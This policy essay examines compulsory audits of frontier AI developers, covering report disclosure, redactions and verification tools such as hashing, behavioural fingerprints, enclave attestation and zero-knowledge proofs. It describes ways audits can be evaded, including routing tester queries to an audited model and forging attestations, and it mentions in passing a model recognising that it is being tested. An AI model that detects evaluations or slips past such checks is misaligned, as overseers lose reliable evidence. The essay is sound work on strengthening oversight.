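In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most detailed case by a developer for compulsory audits. He explains that the company favoured disclosure laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and early rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have since shown what form the dangers take. He now wants rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that would require a qualified third party to test for four dangers: cyberattacks,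 biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

The best argument for this power is that the alternatives let a company launch a model that its auditor has just called dangerous. If launching a month early is worth $200 million to a developer, a $3 million fine will not make it wait. The rules would apply to Amodei's company, Anthropic, which gives his case some credibility, but they would also apply to every competitor that now spends less on safety than it does.

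An AI regulator would have to rely on judgement much more than an aviation regulator does. American regulators expect the chance of a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be about one in a billion for each hour of flight. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that by test flights alone would take three billion hours without a failure, so manufacturers instead calculate the figure from the known failure rates of individual parts. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, and no government has decided how unlikely an AI catastrophe must be.

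A regulator with the power to block releases would sometimes be wrong. Suppose 10 of every 200 new models are too dangerous to release, and an evaluation catches 80% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would block eight dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about 70% of its decisions to block would be mistakes. That could still be worthwhile if a dangerous release might kill thousands of people and a mistaken block costs a month's sales. But a failed evaluation should first lead to a short delay and a review by different evaluators, with a right to appeal. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, which a company could reasonably fear from any government that also buys its products.

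The Trump administration has preferred to persuade AI companies rather than regulate them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised this cooperative approach, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". The advantage of this approach is speed, as the accord should produce auditors about three months after its signing, while Illinois will take almost 18 months. However, the companies can drop the auditors just as quickly.

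### Private auditors or government testers

If audits become compulsory, Amodei would accept as auditors either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The private option follows the idea of regulatory markets, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out in 2019. In their model, a government decides what safety outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators, and each developer must buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators compete to find better methods and can pay more than a government can.

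They could also compete by being lenient, as the auditors did in Gujarat, so the government would still need its own experts to re-check their work. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a defence in lawsuits over harm. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, and an even stronger one to look for the easiest certifier. Illinois law offers a partial remedy. It makes large developers share the state's cost of running its scheme, and the same levy could pay auditors chosen by the state, though Illinois does not use it for audits.

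Government testers have no clients to lose, can use classified knowledge about weapons, and can compel a company to cooperate if the law allows it. The United States has moved some way towards government testing. An executive order in June provided for up to 30 days of government access to a new model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* report that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14. Thirty days is longer than any outside evaluator was known to have had at the start of the year, but it is a maximum and includes weekends.

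The public learns little from tests like these. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the administration to publish its framework for advanced AI and warns of a loss of public trust. The signatories range from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. Their complaint is fair, since a government can publish its criteria and a brief result for each model without revealing how to make a weapon. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the task force has told developers to report incidents, but a report to the government does not by itself inform anyone else.

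Private auditors and government scientists have different strengths, so a sensible law would use both. Private auditors are well suited to spending months reviewing a company's records and controls and interviewing its staff. Government scientists should test whether models could help someone build weapons, and only a public body that answers to the courts should be able to block a release. The EU has roughly this arrangement, although its code of practice gives private evaluators a narrower job.

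### Cost, newcomers and box-ticking

The auditor's fee is a weak objection to auditing these companies. A basic audit at the top of the estimated range, $600,000, would cost a company just above the Illinois threshold about 0.12% of its revenue. An intensive audit at $5 million would cost it 1%, which is noticeable but bearable. Delay is a larger burden than the fee, but an annual audit that cannot hold up a release causes little delay. Desai worries that smaller developers could not afford the same process and suggests matching the requirements to the risk.

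Illinois's revenue threshold protects small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with no sales could raise billions from investors and train a model as capable as anyone's without needing an audit. Releasing the model's weights for free would bring in little revenue, yet it could be the riskiest thing the company did. Amodei's proposal would use only a computing threshold, which would cover this start-up but could miss an efficient model that needed less computing power. It would be better to base the audit requirement on a model's measured abilities, and to use a computing threshold only to determine which models must be measured.

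Critics charge that established companies want audits in order to keep out newcomers, and it is reasonable to ask why OpenAI and Anthropic both support compulsory checks. That motive doesn't easily explain the Illinois law, because its threshold exempts most challengers while the law burdens established companies. The criticism would be stronger if the largest developers wrote the test, as they might through their planned standards body, or if a federal law replaced stricter state rules with milder ones they had helped draft.

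The most serious of these objections is that audits can become box-ticking. Once a law specifies an audit, companies and auditors can learn to produce the required document at the lowest cost, and this could easily happen with the Illinois report. A more detailed law would not necessarily help, because its details would soon be out of date. Regulators could instead require the auditor to say whether the company's tests would have shown that the model was dangerous if it were. That question has no standard answer. In the biology example, the auditor would have to state in a signed report that a microbiology quiz would not have shown the danger. Illinois already requires the lead auditor to sign the report and describe the methods, and from 2029 its emergency management agency must suggest improvements to the law each year, so the state could add such a question without starting again.

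## What an audit can credibly tell the public

Most people who rely on an audit will read a few published pages and none of the evidence behind them. Readers need to learn from those pages what the auditor examined, who could change the text and how long the conclusion will hold.

### What a public report should state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The section on scope should say what the auditor left out and why, for example because the auditor lacked time or was refused access. The company's board, its senior executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

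A summary for the biology example might look like this (the details are fictional):

| Item | What the summary could say |
|---|---|
| Scope | Biological misuse of the public chatbot, with filters on and off. We did not examine internal versions or the security of the weights. |
| Access received | Six weeks, a version without refusal training, 2,000 test transcripts, nine interviews |
| Access refused | Fine-tuning. The company cited security. |
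| Taken on the company's word | That nobody uses a less restricted version |
| Control over this text | The company could remove confidential details but could not change or block our conclusions. |
| Redactions | Four, all for public safety. None affects our conclusions. |
| Conclusion | The filters work as the company describes. Its microbiology quiz could not have shown whether the model helps novices. |
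| Assurance | AAL-1. We would probably have missed deliberate concealment. |
| Expiry | In six months, or as soon as the company changes the model, the filters or the way it routes requests |

Companies will probably resist the row on refused access. Without it, readers can't tell an audit in which the company granted every request from one in which it refused the important ones. The row on the company's word also matters, because the sources Homewood and colleagues list for reviewers include signed statements from managers. Signing makes a manager answerable for a false statement, but it is not independent evidence that the statement is true.

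Some of these disclosures take only a few lines. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the November assessment of the company's AI research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews.

Control over the text of an audit report is more contentious. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies tried to control what independent evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI said its cuts protect confidential information. Both practices can be reasonable, but readers need to know whether the company could remove only trade secrets or also the evaluator's conclusions.

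Brundage and colleagues propose tying each conclusion to a model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. A material change would automatically downgrade the conclusion until the auditor had reviewed it again. Nobody has yet agreed which changes are material, and a two-line edit to a model's standing instructions could matter more than a new version number. The proposal also includes a public web page listing each company's auditor and latest conclusions, updated after any material change.

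### Vouching for passages the public cannot read

Anthropic gives evaluators access to material it considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and lets them publish their conclusions. An evaluator who has read the full text can also judge whether the public version is misleading.

METR asks what kind of material has been redacted and how much, whether it agrees with the stated reason, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighs the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing material bears on any of METR's disagreements with the report. The answer to the last question is the most useful to readers, because a company can have a good reason for hiding a fact that would change their minds.

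Anthropic removed five passages from its report on Claude Opus 4.6. It labelled four as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for removing the fifth, and METR would have added operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The removed text had little influence on METR's conclusions. These small complaints make METR's endorsement more believable, since METR had evidently compared each label with the removed text.

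Omissions are harder to police than redactions because nothing in the text shows readers that something is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had marked no redactions for METR to assess. However, Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left them out. Auditors should also say whether they saw any important fact that the public version leaves out.

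In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was literally true, so only someone who had read both versions could have shown how close the estimate was to two.

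Anthropic said its heavy redactions to METR's November assessment were meant to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing secrets. Readers of such a report are relying almost entirely on METR's judgement. An auditor could give two conclusions, one from all the evidence and one from the public evidence alone, so that readers could compare them and see how much they are taking on trust.

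### How far a clean report should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's safeguards have a serious flaw. Companies without such a flaw get a clean report 95% of the time, because auditors occasionally raise a false alarm. These figures, like the others in this example, are illustrative. If companies with a serious flaw also get a clean report half the time, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

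(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%

With a stricter auditor, who gives flawed companies a clean report only one time in ten, it is

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%

Suppose a weak auditor and a strict auditor each review the same 1,000 developers, 100 of which are flawed. Both pass 855 of the 900 sound developers, but the weak auditor also passes 50 flawed ones, while the strict auditor passes ten. The two might publish identical reports, but a pass from the strict auditor is much stronger evidence that a developer is sound.

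How much a clean report reassures readers also depends on what they believed before the audit. Someone who thought a flaw was 40% likely would still put the chance at 26% after a clean report from the weak auditor, and at 6.6% after one from the strict auditor. Two people with different initial estimates can therefore reason correctly from the same report and still disagree about the company.

A bad report should change a reader's estimate more. The weak auditor fails 50 flawed developers and 45 sound ones, so a reader who started with a 10% chance of a flaw should raise that estimate to about 53%. A bad report from the strict auditor should raise it to about 67%. Even then, about one failed company in three is sound, so it is worth reading the auditor's objections as well as the verdict.

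A clean report from an audit at one of the lower AALs should reassure someone who worries about carelessness much more than someone who thinks the company is lying. Suppose the original 10% consists of an 8% chance of an honest mistake and a 2% chance of deliberate concealment. Such an audit might catch nine in ten mistakes but no concealment. After a clean report, the total chance of a flaw falls to about 3.2%, and concealment makes up about 70% of that.

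Researchers have measured these rates for pollution auditors in Gujarat, but nobody has done so for frontier AI auditors. AI developers could plant faults, such as an altered test score or a disabled filter, and count how many the auditors find. If auditors missed five of 20 planted faults, the reader in the first example could replace the guessed miss rate of one-half with one-quarter, and a clean report would reduce the 10% chance to about 2.8%. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so this test would probably overstate how well auditors find real faults.

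### Reports that never appear

The calculations above assume that the company publishes whatever report it gets. A company that is free to choose will publish the good ones.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that hiding bad news can be futile. Suppose auditors grade five companies, one at each grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and customers know that all five have a grade. If every company stays silent, customers assume an average of 3, so the companies with a 4 and a 5 publish. The remaining three average 2, so the company with a 3 publishes, and then the one with a 2 does the same. The company with a 1 has no reason to publish, but customers can infer its grade because it is the only one still silent.

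Customers can infer a bad report from a company's silence only if they know that an audit took place. In the earlier example of the weak auditor, the reader began with a 10% suspicion. If the reader knows that the company was audited and would have published a clean report, silence means a bad report, and the suspicion should rise to 53%. If only half of companies have audits, and nobody knows which, silence should raise it only to about 14%, because a silent company may never have hired an auditor.

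A company can also commission several audits quietly and publish only the best. If a flawed company hires three weak auditors who judge independently, it has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one clean report. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the company is flawed, then sees one clean report. If the reader knows the company chose the best of three audits, that estimate should fall only to about 8.9%. A reader who didn't know about the other two audits would lower it to 5.5%.

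Selective publication can badly distort a record, as it did with antidepressant trials. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what had appeared in journals. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 others, journals never published 22, published 11 in a form that made them look positive, and published only three as the agency had judged them. A doctor who read the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the agency's figure was 51%. The researchers could work this out only because the agency had its own list of the trials.

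METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could have the same problem. METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether others started and dropped out. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each omission is reasonable, but the practice makes the absence of criticism less informative.

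Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of Opus 4.6 altogether, a power METR hopes to limit to redactions in future. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked what had happened to it if Anthropic had suppressed the result.

A public register would give every audit this protection. Before work began, the auditor would record the company's name, the scope, the questions, the criteria for passing and the due date for the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance, as scientists do, so that auditors cannot adjust the criteria after seeing the results. A register of the audits themselves would also expose missing reports. It should mark overdue reports prominently, because people tend not to notice what is absent. In experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca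 and Daniel Martin found that people were too trusting when others withheld information.

Companies could get round a voluntary register by registering an audit only once it was going well. Accredited auditors could prevent this by refusing unregistered work. The Illinois law will partly solve the problem for the companies it covers, since everyone will know that they must publish a report. The White House accord does less, because the six companies that promised to hire auditors by 31 December did not promise to publish anything. Since the public knows about the promise to hire auditors, a long silence in 2027 should still raise some suspicion.

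Some test plans are too sensitive to put in a register. The auditor could instead publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. A regulator who later received the plan could recalculate the hash and confirm that the auditor had not changed the plan since publishing the hash.

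### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

The same technique can identify a model. The developer calculates a hash of the weights, the filters and the standing instructions. The auditor confirms on the company's computers that the version under test produces the same hash, and prints that hash in the report. If the auditor returns in six months and finds a different hash, the weights, filters or instructions have changed. An ordinary processor can hash a terabyte of weights in well under an hour.

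A customer cannot do this check, because the files stay on the company's servers and the customer sees only the model's answers. Researchers have therefore developed behavioural fingerprints. The tester asks the audited version and the public product the same questions many times, and calculates whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from one model.

In 2025, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin presented a test for whether a service is running an altered version of a model. With an average of ten answers per question, it typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and found that 11 gave answers that did not match those of the originals. This shows that the name on a product is weak evidence of which exact model is answering, though a mismatch is not necessarily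 fraud, since a service may compress a model to save money.

Behavioural fingerprints are much less useful for checking safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that little research has examined whether fingerprints can detect changes to a product's standing instructions or filters. In the earlier example, engineers sent a tenth of all requests through a cheaper filter. Ordinary questions would not reveal the change, because the filter acts only on dangerous ones. A dishonest developer could also recognise the tester's questions and send only those to the audited version. Testers can make this harder by using many accounts and mixing their questions with ordinary ones.

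### Hardware that records which test ran

The secure enclaves described earlier, which are sealed-off parts of a chip, can also produce evidence of what happened inside them, through a process called remote attestation:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. The enclave loads the model, the test questions and the program that marks the answers, and calculates a hash of each.
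3. It runs the test and signs a record of the hashes and the score.
4. Anyone can check the signature with a public key from the manufacturer, and compare the hashes with those in the audit report.

In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran safety tests on a Llama 3.1 model in this way. Like the OpenMined pilot, it did not involve a frontier company's commercial system. The loss of speed is modest, at least on a single chip. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The main difficulty is likely to be adapting a developer's software.

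The main weakness of secure enclaves is that developers have physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted data passing between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys. With these keys they could forge attestations for Intel and AMD processors and undermine Nvidia's. Manufacturers generally design enclaves to resist malicious software and do not promise to stop someone who opens the machine. An audit has to account for physical tampering because the company under audit may own the machine. An independent data centre could run the test instead, or inspectors could seal and film the servers, but either arrangement means trusting more people.

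Attestation also covers only what someone loads into the enclave. It can show that a model with a given hash scored 2% on a given test, but not that the company has no other model.

### Proving an answer without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For a language model, the proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. The reader has to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the chip or the person operating it.

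The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. When the model answers a question, the developer's software translates the calculation into a very large set of equations. It then produces a short proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy those equations and lead to that answer. A verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. A developer that used a different model would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passed.

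Producing these proofs takes a lot of computing. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues proved a run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 Wenjie Qu and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype, FlashProve, which the company has released for anyone to use. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times.

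If a 3,000-question test normally costs $30 to run, proving that the audited model produced every answer would cost roughly $2,100 to $2,850, which an auditor could afford. Proving every answer that a company gives its customers would be prohibitively expensive, but the company could commit to each answer as it sent it, and the auditor could later pick one in every thousand at random for proof. This would add about 7% to 9.5% to the company's computing bill. The auditor must choose after the company has committed, or the company could use the audited model only for the answers it expected to prove. By the 3/n rule, 300 correct proofs in a row would show with 95% confidence that a substitute model had produced no more than about 1% of the answers.

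Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But to verify such limits, inspectors would mostly need to know about training, and a proof about one answer doesn't show what the company's other computers are doing. Brundage and colleagues want research on "proof-of-training" methods, which would account for how a company had used its computing power and so limit the size of any model it could be hiding.

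A proof that a model gave a particular answer also doesn't show that the answer was marked correctly. The developer can prove the score too if a program does the marking, as in a multiple-choice quiz, but if a biologist has to judge whether laboratory instructions would work, readers still have to trust the biologist. The proof covers a filter only if the developer has committed to the filter as well. No proof can show that the model didn't recognise that it was being tested, or that the questions were the right ones to ask.

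Brundage and colleagues say that public certificates of this kind could remove the need for a trusted auditor. This is plausible for narrow claims, such as which model gave an answer, but much less plausible for a claim that a company is managing its risks well, because nobody knows how to express that mathematically.

### What the public hears

AP (2026) summarized METR's November assessment as saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This is a fair short summary, but METR's claim was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, so a year could bring less than 16 months' worth of progress at the old rate, or three years' worth. Brinsa adds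 that this was the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

The evidence behind the figure was also imprecise. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. This lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

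The most serious omission is the phrase "on well-specified tasks". METR found in its *Frontier Risk Report* that AI agents did best where progress was easy to check and much worse at strategy. A reader who hears only "twice as quickly" may assume that the models are improving that fast at everything, including the abilities that would matter most if a model turned against its developer.

The word "audit" can mislead people. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, but that some people had been confused about this. Accountants call a similar problem the expectation gap. Many people take a clean financial audit to mean that a company is healthy and honest, although the auditor has concluded only that its accounts give a fair picture of its finances. People who hear that an AI developer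 has "passed an audit" will probably conclude that its products are safe, even if the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its own procedures.

Auditors can narrow the gap by writing a one-sentence conclusion that includes the main limitation, which is harder to distort than a careful paragraph on page 40. They can also restrict how companies use their findings. Under American securities law, a company that includes an auditor's report in the documents for a public share offering must first get the auditor's written consent. An AI auditor could put a similar condition in its contract for advertisements and press releases. The developer in the biology example could then announce that an independent auditor had found its filters to work as described, but only if it disclosed in the same announcement that the test could not have shown whether the model helps novices.
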